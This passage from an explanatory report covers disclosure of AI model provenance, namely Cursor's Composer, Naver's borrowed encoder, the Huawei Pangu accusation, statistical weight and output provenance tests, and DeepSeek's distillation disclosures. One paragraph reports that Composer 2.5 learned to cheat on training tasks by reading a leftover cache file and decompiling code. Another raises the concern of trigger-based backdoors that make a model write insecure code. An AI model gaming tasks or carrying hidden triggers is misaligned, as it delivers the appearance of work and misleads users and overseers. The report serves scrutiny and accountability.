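Cursor could have had all of these advantages and still named the base model. VentureBeat and The Decoder both suspect that Cursor wanted to look like a lab able to build its own frontier model, and VentureBeat adds that a Chinese base was politically awkward. These explanations are reasonable, but they are inferences.

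Buyers had practical reasons to want the base model's name. A letter of 29 April from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) noted that more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted Cursor and that the tool may process login systems, encryption code and trade secrets. Some organisations can't accept a Chinese base model. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) is otherwise fairly positive about Composer 2.5 but calls the base a "procurement non-starter" for federal and other regulated work. Buyers who rule out Chinese base models couldn't apply that rule to Composer 2 on launch day, because its base wasn't named.

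The lawmakers' security claims are less well supported. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said that the Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but the announcement does not identify one in Kimi K2.5 or Composer 2. Moolenaar also warned that Chinese developers could pass customers' data to their government. Downloaded weights do not send data back to their developer, so that risk depends on who runs the model, and Cursor's partner Fireworks is a US company. But hosting a model in the United States would not remove a backdoor, such as training that makes the model write insecure code when it meets a particular trigger.

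Only testing can address that concern, and Cursor's public documents contain no safety tests of Kimi K2.5 or of either Composer model. Cursor chose its base on coding ability and efficiency. Its technical report describes further tests of how Composer handles ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that call for an answer rather than an edit, but these don't show whether the model will help write malware. The report comes closest to the subject in a note under the benchmark table, where Cursor reports that OpenAI's safety filters refused eight tasks across two OpenAI models and that it scored those tasks as zero. Cursor gives no refusal figures for Composer 2.

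Cursor was more forthcoming about a problem in Composer 2.5's training. The model learned to cheat on some synthetic tasks that required it to rebuild deleted code. In one case it used a leftover cache file to work out a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor says it caught these cases with monitoring tools, but it didn't report how often the finished model behaves this way. Handyai notes that Cursor launched the model without a system card.

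Cursor may have run safety tests privately. The committees asked Cursor for every security audit, red-team exercise and backdoor check of the Chinese models in its products, or an explanation if there were none. They also asked what it had done, or would do, to show customers in real time which model was processing their data and that model's country of origin. Answers were due by 13 May. The July update mentions "productive discussions" with the company but contains no test results.

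## HyperCLOVA X: a borrowed vision encoder in a national competition

Unlike Cursor, the South Korean internet company Naver published its model's weights. Its cloud business, Naver Cloud, released HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think on 29 December 2025. Just over a week later, Korean newspapers reported that the model's vision encoder closely matched one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver had entered the model in a state-funded contest to build a domestic AI model, and on 15 January 2026 the government disqualified it.

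### The contest and its conditions

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could keep using if American or Chinese companies raised their prices or withdrew their licences. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that 15 groups applied and the ministry chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The government subsidised chips, data and recruitment, and planned to eliminate one group about every six months until two remained.

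The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reports that the ministry required contestants to design and pretrain a domestic model from scratch. Fine-tuned versions of foreign models did not qualify, and there could be no licensing problems with other companies' models. "From scratch" usually means that training starts from random numbers rather than from weights that someone else has trained.

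This test is fairly clear for a single language model but much less clear for a system that joins several networks. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that the detailed guidelines focused on the main model and left room for interpretation on encoders and tokenizers. Naver was the only contestant to present models that handled images and audio as well as text, so this ambiguity posed the greatest risk to Naver.

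Press reports also differ on the names of the two models, with some calling Naver's "32B Sync" and Alibaba's "Qwen 2.4". Naver calls its model "HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think" in the release announcement and *HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B* on the Hugging Face model card. "Sync" is probably a mistranslation of the Korean spelling of "Think". In its technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026), Naver identifies the Alibaba model as Qwen2.5-VL and cites Alibaba's paper on it.

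### How the encoder connects to the language model

Naver's encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then combine information from nearby patches, so that a few dark pixels can be recognized as part of a letter. A linear adapter (a single-layer projector) converts the results into lists of 5,120 numbers, the length the language model uses for each text token. The model can therefore process the image and the user's question as one sequence. An image takes up at most about 3,000 tokens.

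Anyone can see this arrangement in the public code that runs the model. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, shows a Qwen2.5 vision transformer followed by one linear layer and then Naver's language model. The code shows that Naver used Alibaba's design, but not whether it also used Alibaba's weights. Finding that out required comparing the weights of the two encoders.

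### What a similarity of 99.51% shows

According to Lee, an analysis posted to the developer community found a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the two encoders' weights and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their overall size. Multiply the matching entries, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

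cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If a = (3, −4) and b = (4, −3), the products of their matching entries are 12 and 12, which add up to 24. Each list has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, or 96%. If b were (4, 3) instead, the products would be 12 and −12, and the similarity would be zero.

If two companies train the same encoder design separately from random starting points, the agreements and disagreements between most of their weights roughly cancel out, and the similarity is close to zero. A score of 99.51% across all of an encoder's hundreds of millions of weights would be extremely unlikely without copying. But an untouched copy would score 100%. If the two sets of weights have the same overall size, 99.51% means the difference between them is about a tenth of that size. A copied encoder that Naver had trained further could easily get this score. The score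 doesn't show how much any further training changed what the encoder can recognise.

High similarity scores can also be misleading, as an accusation against Upstage had just shown. The accuser claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B copied GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, partly because the two models' "layer norm" weights were similar. These weights rescale the signals inside a network and tend to be positive numbers of similar size even in unrelated models. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 99.5%, although one rises where the other falls. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing them, and here it gives −1, the lowest possible score. The high Pearson correlation for Naver's encoder therefore makes this kind of false match much less likely.

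At a public session on 2 January, Upstage answered the accusation by presenting training logs and checkpoints to show that it had trained its model from random weights. The accuser apologised for drawing a conclusion from the layer norm values alone. Naver, by contrast, admitted using Alibaba's encoder, so nobody needed the stronger statistical tests that researchers use when a developer denies copying.

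### What Naver had already disclosed

Naver didn't mention Qwen in its release announcement, which advertised an expansion strategy "built from the ground up". The model card has a diagram with a box labelled "Vision Encoder" but doesn't say where the encoder came from. A copy of the card from June 2026 still had "TBU" in place of a citation for the technical report, which suggests Naver had changed little on the card since the release.

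Naver submitted the *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* report on 3 January, after the release but before the dispute reached the newspapers. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* states that the model "adopts the Vision Transformer (ViT) architecture from Qwen2.5-VL". This is true but describes only the design. A reader could reasonably have assumed that the two encoders shared only a design, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 do. The best clue that the encoder also inherited weights is Naver's remark that it "remains unfrozen throughout training". Naver would have had little reason to say this about an encoder that started from random weights, since it would be useless without training.

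Naver was much clearer about other parts. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team, 2026), the report on a smaller model released the same day, states that Naver reused a pretrained image tokenizer, TA-Tok, and a pretrained audio encoder, and kept both frozen. The report identifies the audio encoder only by a citation, but Kan and colleagues report that it also came from the Qwen family. For the vision encoder, the report again mentions only the "architecture". Yet it describes a first stage that trained the adapter while the vision encoder stayed frozen, which makes sense only if the encoder had already been trained.

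The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) also named a borrowed vision encoder, SigLIP-2, in an experimental image-reading version of an earlier model, so Naver already knew how to write this kind of disclosure. The contest gave it a motive to be vague about Qwen, but it was open about the audio encoder in another model from the same project, which makes a deliberate plan to hide foreign weights less likely.

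On 14 January, about a week after confirming the reuse to reporters, Naver introduced both models in a blog post, *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (Naver, 2026), that still didn't give the source of the vision encoder.

### Is an encoder part of the model?

Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable, and a company representative said in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* that Naver could switch to its own encoder later. Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which only passes signals to the brain, and said it had developed the "brain", the language model, entirely in-house. It called its choice of a proven external encoder an engineering decision and said it had trained the encoder further on Korean material.

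This has some merit. Another developer removed the encoder and published the rest as a text-only model, *HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Text-Think-32B*, which shows that the language model can work without it. According to that developer, the encoder has about 600 million weights, less than 2% of the total. The newspapers reported 12%, but they may have confused its share of the weights with its share of memory. Naver lists about 8 GB of graphics memory for the encoder out of 68 GB for the whole system, which is 12%.

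Critics replied that an encoder also interprets an image, because it determines which features to emphasise, and therefore does part of the brain's work. They have a point, since the language model never receives the pixels. If the encoder fails to capture a digit on a photographed invoice, the language model can only predict it from context.

Replacing the encoder is also harder than "replaceable" suggests. Naver had trained the adapter and the language model to work with this encoder's output. A new encoder would represent the same picture with different numbers, so Naver would have to retrain at least the adapter, probably adjust the language model too, and repeat its image tests.

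The critics worried mainly that Alibaba might change or withdraw its licence. Lee quotes an industry expert who thought Naver might then be unable to maintain the model. That probably overstates the risk. Many Qwen models use Apache 2.0, whose copyright licence is irrevocable, so new terms would normally affect only later versions. But Alibaba uses more than one licence, and Naver's report doesn't specify which size of Qwen2.5-VL the encoder came from, so readers can't tell which terms apply.

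Dependence is a more serious problem when the encoder has a fault. Naver can't explain exactly what data Alibaba used to train it, and further training may not remove its faults, as Zhang and colleagues found with SigLIP2. The Korean research institute KETI has published a multimodal model that it describes as derived from HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B. Users who follow that reference to Naver's model card won't learn that a flaw reported in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder might affect the model they are using.

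### The decision, and Naver's own encoder

Benchmarks made up 40% of the first-round score, expert review 35% and user testing 25%. NC AI came last. Kan and colleagues report that the other four should have advanced on these scores, but that the government disqualified Naver separately because of the Qwen encoders. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced.

The ministry accepted that contestants might use open-source technology. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project*, the ministry said it was "a minimum requirement for model independence to initialize the weights" before training. In response to the licensing worry, it added that any open-source technology must be free from outside control and interference.

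The ministry then opened a supplementary round for a fourth place, which went to Motif Technologies, a small start-up. Digital Today reports that Naver chose not to enter the round, while Kan and colleagues write that Naver offered to replace the Qwen parts and the government refused to reinstate it. These accounts could both be true. In September, The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reported that Naver would lead another state-backed model project despite its disqualification.

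By then Naver had built its own encoder. *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (Naver, 2026), published on 23 June, introduced HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a vision encoder with about 637 million weights. Naver states that it trained the encoder from "fully random initialization", with no external weights, on image-text pairs in Korean and English, about 30 billion samples in all. It then connected the encoder to a small language model, trained the two together so that the encoder would pick up fine detail, and discarded the language model. Naver also trained its own audio encoder.

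This disclosure is far more exact than January's, although outsiders would need records like Upstage's to confirm that the weights started out random. Naver used the new encoders in a model with 4 billion weights, which beat the 8B Omni model on every benchmark in its comparison. The smaller model also had a different language model and extra training in reasoning, so the gains can't be attributed to the encoders alone. It scored 92.9 on reading documents, against 95.0 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-VL-4B, and 66.6 on a test of visual mathematics, against 62.8. Naver was evidently able to make its own encoder, as it had claimed, but it demonstrated this in a new small model five months after the decision. It did not demonstrate a quick swap inside the 32B model it had entered.

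### A rule settled after submission

The ministry's position on "from scratch" became definite only after the contestants had presented their models on 30 December.

| When | The ministry's position | Did it allow a borrowed encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals, 2025 | Domestic design and pretraining, no fine-tuned foreign models, no licensing problems | Unclear |
| Upstage dispute, early January 2026 | A model qualifies if its weights start from random values and its logs and checkpoints confirm this; reused pretrained weights do not qualify | Probably not, but the dispute was about a whole language model |
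| 7 January | No specific criteria for "from scratch" | Undecided |
| 15 January | Developers must initialise the weights and then train them | No |

Naver should have seen the risk of disqualification. Choi Byungho, who directs the AI Research Institute at Korea University, told The Asia Business Daily that the model was unlikely to qualify under a strict reading of the call for proposals. But in the same article, a ministry official called the question of where an AI model begins "an abstract concept with varying opinions". It is hard to defend disqualifying Naver eight days later under a rule that the official had said did not exist.

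The contest worked well for uncovering reuse. Kan and colleagues note that contestants had to release all their technical components openly, so anyone could compare the weights, and someone did within days.

The contest did less to encourage clear disclosure. In its stated reasons, the ministry cited what Naver reused and didn't mention how Naver described it. Naver would apparently have lost its place even if it had written in December that it started from Qwen2.5-VL's weights. With a rule on components in the call for proposals and a form for listing each one's starting weights, Naver could have chosen between entering its own encoder and leaving images out.

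Some academics prefer a different test. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is whether the developer has the rights and control to modify and run the model independently. Naver might have kept its place under that test, but the ministry would have needed to know the exact source and licence of every component.

The ministry's test covers only weights in the finished model. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* also describes how Naver adapted an existing open-source tokenizer, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to help select Korean training documents, and had language models write synthetic data. None of this puts another company's weights into the model, so a contestant could do all of it and still count as having built its model from scratch.

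## Pangu Pro MoE: testing weights for undeclared reuse

In July 2025, the Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei was accused of reusing an Alibaba model in its language model Pangu Pro MoE. Unlike Naver, Huawei denied the reuse, and outsiders had to judge the accusation from the weights.

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), claiming that Huawei had made the model, which has 72 billion weights, by "upcycling" Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling turns an ordinary, or dense, model into a mixture-of-experts model. The developer typically copies parts of each layer several times to create the experts, keeps the rest, and trains the enlarged model further.

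### The accusation and the denial

The paper lists six authors and no institution. Zhang Xinyue (2025), in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*, describes the author as an unnamed person who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that a copy is still available in the Wayback Machine.

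Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed Pangu Pro MoE itself and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that it had not continued the training of another company's model.

HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang Yushuo, 2025) quotes the lab as saying that it had used some open-source code from other language models and had marked the copyright as their licences required. That explanation is reasonable, and a copyright line in the code, like the "deepseek" script in Moonshot's K2 release, is poor evidence about where the weights came from.

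Around the same time, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Pangu alleged in a post that Huawei staff had repackaged Qwen models. Both the allegation and the writer's identity are unverified, so the post adds little to what anyone can measure in the published files.

### What HonestAGI measured

Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) that control how the model relates tokens to each other. HonestAGI's method reduces each matrix to a single number.

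1. Take one type of matrix, such as the query matrix, and calculate the standard deviation of its entries in each layer. This measures how widely the entries spread around their average.
2. List the results from the first layer to the last.
3. Normalise the list by subtracting its average and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that a model with larger weights overall can be compared with one that has smaller weights.
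4. Correlate the list with the same list from the other model. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches the shorter list by filling in values between its points.

Here is an invented example with four layers. The standard deviations are in thousandths.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Correlation with A |
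|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Model B, made by training A further | 11 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 0.99 |
| Model C, unrelated | 30 | 36 | 38 | 48 | 0.99 |
| Model D, unrelated | 20 | 10 | 14 | 12 | −0.50 |

Comparing A with C starts with normalising both lists. A becomes −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and C becomes −1.23, −0.31, 0 and 1.54. Multiplying the matching entries and averaging the four products gives 0.99.

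Yoon and colleagues reported correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. The average is 0.927.

### Why 0.927 is not enough

Model C in the example scores as highly as Model B, although it is unrelated to A, because its standard deviations also grow with depth and the method detects only that pattern. A query matrix in Qwen2.5-14B has about 26 million entries, and the method reduces them to their standard deviation, which would stay the same if the entries were shuffled at random. This makes it hard to hide reuse by rearranging weights, but it also means that a match doesn't show that any individual weights correspond. Zhang Xinyue reports that developers on Chinese forums raised much the same objection.

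How strongly a score of 0.927 suggests reuse depends on what unrelated models score. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so unrelated models often score well above zero. The Pangu result is only just above the range for pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family, which scored from about 0.4 to 0.9. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later tested a measure abbreviated "PDF", apparently HonestAGI's "parameter distribution fingerprinting", and found that it "saturates at high values" for models of independent origin. Two rival measures stayed near zero on the same models.

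Twelve models make 66 pairs, many of them from the same few developers. That sample is too small to estimate how often unrelated models correlate above 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate. They calculated the statistical significance of their correlations, but the usual calculation tests whether a correlation differs from zero, and on this measure correlations between unrelated models often do.

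The researchers also checked some models with a documented parent, including NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, and found nearly identical curves. This shows that derived models tend to score highly on similarity, but not that a model with a high score is likely to be derived.

Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen2.5-14B is dense. This difference does not rule out reuse by Huawei, because upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and can leave the attention matrices in place. Yoon and colleagues found similar curves for Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the dense model that Alibaba had upcycled to make it. They also called the chance of such a match arising independently between a dense and a mixture-of-experts model "extremely low", but did not calculate it. Developers who use similar starting values, learning rates and training schedules could produce similar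 curves in models of either type without reusing weights.

HonestAGI therefore had a good reason to investigate Pangu, but not proof.

### A stronger test of the same two models

In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University compared the two models' weights directly in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*. Zhang began with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each token. The models have different tokenizers but share 101,486 tokens, and both represent each token with 5,120 numbers, or channels.

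Two models trained separately may both learn that "cat" is close to "dog", but nothing makes them store this in the same channels, because the random starting weights largely determine what each channel does. Zhang calculated the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. This rotation mixes every channel with every other if the models are unrelated, but mostly maps each channel to a single counterpart if one model derives from the other.

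The test statistic adds up how strongly each channel matches its counterpart under the best possible pairing. For Pangu and Qwen, it was 3,862 out of a maximum of 5,120.

Zhang then estimated a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the models were unrelated. For a score c and n channels, the estimate is

p ≈ n! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor n! is the number of ways to pair up the channels, and it corrects for having picked the best pairing. With n = 5,120, a score of about 280 would have passed Zhang's p-value threshold of 2 × 10⁻²³. The actual score gives a p-value of roughly 10 to the power of minus 3.2 million.

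That figure may be far from exact. Zhang warns that the formula assumes exact arithmetic, while developers train models with rounded numbers, and that the errors could halve the score in a bad case. Even then, the p-value would be about 10 to the power of minus 790,000, so rounding can't explain the result.

The test also gave the expected results on other models. It found no link between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, despite their similar designs, or between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. It did find the known link between Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 models that Meta cut down from it. To check whether shared training data could cause a false alarm, Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of starting weights and two datasets. Sharing starting weights produced a match even when the data differed, but sharing only the data did not.

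Zhang found similar matches in Pangu's attention matrices and in its shared expert, the part of each layer that processes every token, and concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. The test is symmetrical, so it can't show which model came first, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months earlier. Huawei's denial predates this analysis and doesn't address it, but Huawei could respond with training logs and early checkpoints like Upstage's.

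Together, the two analyses make it very likely that Huawei started from Qwen's weights, though nearly all of the support comes from the second. If Huawei did, the reuse itself was probably allowed, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The problem would be the statement that Huawei trained the model from scratch. Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report and wrote that core contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but weights contain no evidence of what the contributors knew.

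### Three tests with measured error rates

Researchers have developed several provenance tests, which check statistically whether one model descends from another. Three of them need different kinds of access. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests for traces of the order in which the suspected parent was trained on its data.

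| | Zhu and colleagues | Nikolić and colleagues | Kuditipudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights of both models | Outputs of both models and of unrelated "control" models | The parent's training data in order, and the suspect's outputs |
| Statistic | Whether matching hidden units are in the same positions | Share of prompts on which two models choose the same next token | Correlation between training order and how likely the suspect finds each text |
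| Reported accuracy | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | 90–95% of reported links were real; found 80–90% of real links | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
| What defeats it | Reordering hidden units, in the exact version | Heavy retraining, deliberate disguise, or badly chosen controls | Training that badly damages the model; missing data records |

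The layers of a language model contain thousands of hidden units, which each respond to some pattern in the input. The order of the units within a layer doesn't affect the output and depends on the model's random starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the units but doesn't reorder them.

Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matches are in the same order. If a layer has four units, those in a fine-tuned copy should match units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the original in that order, which gives a rank correlation of 1. In an unrelated model, they might match units 3, 1, 4 and 2, which gives 0. A perfect match of four units has a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck, but with thousands of units, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

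If the models are independent, every order is equally likely, whatever data the developers used. The p-value is therefore exact, so a tester can set the risk of a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5%. HonestAGI's method doesn't allow this. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for the computer to store. One pair was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

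Anyone can defeat this version by reordering the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version. It matches the units twice, using two sets of weights that must be reordered together, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs. The test also still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

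The second version can compare models with different architectures and locate the parts they share. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize Llama 3.2 3B. The method would suit a disputed upcycling case, or a borrowed component like Naver's encoder.

Nikolić and colleagues compare models' outputs, which requires only the ability to send prompts. They give the suspect and the possible parent the same short random texts and count how often both choose the same next token. They then repeat the count between the suspect and control models known not to be its parent. If the suspect agreed with the possible parent on 500 of 1,000 prompts and with no control on more than 400, sampling error alone would very rarely produce such a gap. They report a link only if the suspect's agreement with the possible parent exceeds its agreement with every control by a statistically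 significant margin, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The researchers used more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. The accuracy in the table comes from tests that used 3,000 prompts per model and searched for a parent among all the candidates. In these tests, 5% to 10% of the reported links were false. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as in the Pangu dispute, nearly all the reported links were real.

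On the larger and more varied of two sets of models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of real links found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported links that were real from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test detects weaker similarities, and some of these exist only because two developers trained on similar material. The choice of controls matters even more than the number of prompts. With just four random controls on the same set, fewer than 10% of the reported links were real. Two medical models may agree simply because both know medicine, so a tester needs other medical models for comparison.

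Other researchers are more sceptical of comparing outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two independently trained models did. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw the same problem in other models. Nikolić and colleagues partly address it by using controls instead of a fixed threshold, but controls can't solve it when an unrelated model behaves more like the suspect than the suspect's parent does.

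Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to test for reuse by measuring the probability that the suspect model assigns to texts from the parent's training data. If it assigns slightly higher probabilities to texts that came later in the parent's training, it probably descends from the parent.

The effect is tiny, with correlations usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. But if the developer shuffled the data before training, an independent model's outputs can't depend on that order, even if it trained on the same texts. The test therefore gives valid p-values without access to the suspect model's weights.

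The researchers tested fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers published their training data. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had obscured their origin but also made them much worse at predicting text. Traces of a model's origin survived long further training. One OLMo model still showed the order of its first pass through the data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, although detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

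The test also exposed an error in official documentation. The model pythia-2.8b-deduped was supposed to be trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its predictions strongly suggest that it was trained on the original.

A harder variant of the test uses only text, such as posts by a suspected bot. One form needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but the tester must retrain copies of the parent model on reshuffled data. In small experiments, the second form could no longer detect reuse once the developer had fine-tuned the suspect model on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

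The main obstacle is that few developers publish their training data, and even fewer publish its order. Moonshot could in principle use its own records to test whether a product contains Kimi, but a customer couldn't. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could release the order of a harmless part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles, so others can check their results.

### What a test can confirm in a disclosure

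When both models' weights are public, outsiders can check a statement such as "fine-tuned from Alder 8B" with great confidence. They can also catch a developer who doesn't disclose using Alder, if they think to test for it.

A claim that a model was trained from scratch is harder to confirm than reuse, because each test compares the model with only one named candidate. Finding no link between Pangu and Llama would not show whether Pangu reused weights from Qwen, and no public test can rule out reuse of a private model that nobody outside the company has seen.

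A positive result also doesn't always identify the exact source. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent count as related, although neither derives from the other. Ruichong Zhang found a strong link between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so a model built on one would probably show a link to both. Like the similarity score for Naver's encoder, a low p-value doesn't measure how much of the parent's behaviour remains.

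Outsiders cannot run weight tests on models with closed weights, such as Google's Gemini models. Comparing the outputs of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would be a poor substitute, because two models from one laboratory probably share much of their training data, and no control model from outside the laboratory shares that data. Composer 2 was a better candidate for comparing outputs because Kimi K2.5 is public, but Cursor's own instructions and software, which sit between the user and the model, would distort the comparison. Companies could solve much of this problem without publishing anything valuable by letting an outside evaluator run a weight test on their premises and report the p-value.

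Some developers teach a model rare facts that a copy would repeat, so that they can recognize the copy even if its weights aren't public. Zhang cites Llama3-V, whose copying of MiniCPM was discovered because both models could read the same rare oracle bone inscriptions, an early form of Chinese writing. A tester can check for this in an ordinary chat window, but only if they know what to ask.

Weight tests can't detect reuse when a developer trained a model only on another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the two start from different random weights. An output test might show that student and teacher give similar answers, but it couldn't show whether the developer copied the teacher's weights or trained the student on its answers.

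## DeepSeek and Nemotron: naming the models whose outputs were used

Weight tests can't detect distillation, so outsiders depend almost entirely on what a developer discloses about the models whose outputs it trained on. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 and V4 models, and NVIDIA, the American chip company that also makes the Nemotron models, have both disclosed a good deal, though often not in the document most people read.

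### How one model's outputs reach another

Developers usually distil from the text of a teacher model's answers. A developer needs only an account with whoever runs the teacher, and can easily keep full records. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), for example, describes distilling two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the text of their solutions alone. The researchers recorded each teacher's version, query dates, reasoning settings and sampling configuration. A company could publish the same details in a few lines, but a company that buys its training answers from a supplier knows only what the supplier tells it.

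A student can learn more if it also sees the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose a teacher completes "The invoice is" with "overdue" at 70%, "unpaid" at 20% and "paid" at 10%. The text shows only the word the teacher picked. The full list also shows that "unpaid" was twice as likely as "paid". Developers commonly measure the gap between student and teacher with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

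D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ s × ln(s / t)

Here s is the student's probability for a token, t is the teacher's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the student gives the three words 50%, 40% and 10%, the terms are −0.168, 0.277 and 0, which add up to 0.109. Training pushes this sum towards zero, which it reaches when the two lists of probabilities match.

Commercial services usually return text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A developer that trains on complete lists of token probabilities is therefore almost certainly running its own copy of the teacher model, and it can name the exact weights file.

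Developers can also train on another model's outputs by accident, because people post chatbot answers online and developers collect them along with the rest of the web. A developer can rarely tell which model wrote a given page, but it can disclose when it collected its pages, how it filtered them and how much AI-written text it found in a sample. If a model's output identifies it as ChatGPT, its developer may have distilled ChatGPT deliberately or may only have collected web pages containing ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

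### DeepSeek, from R1 to V4

In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models from other companies on answers from R1, its reasoning model. It included both R1 and the base model family in each name, and few developers disclose this much even in a full model card. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on R1's answers. The name doesn't include the Qwen version, which DeepSeek listed separately.

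DeepSeek was also unusually frank about the training data for V3-Base, the model from which it made R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the supplement to DeepSeek's peer-reviewed R1 paper in *Nature*, where DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, "without incorporating any synthetic data". DeepSeek added that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base might have learned from those models indirectly. It said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining.

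DeepSeek evidently used "synthetic data" to mean data that someone had generated for training, since otherwise the admission would contradict the first statement. It didn't estimate how many pages were affected. Both statements cover only pretraining, and a developer is more likely to use a teacher model's answers later, when it trains its own model to reason and follow instructions. At that stage, DeepSeek collected thousands of long worked solutions for R1, some from an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero and some by "directly prompting models". Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for disclosing its sources of synthetic data, but not for disclosing how it acquired data overall, because its account of the steps between V3 and R1 was incomplete.

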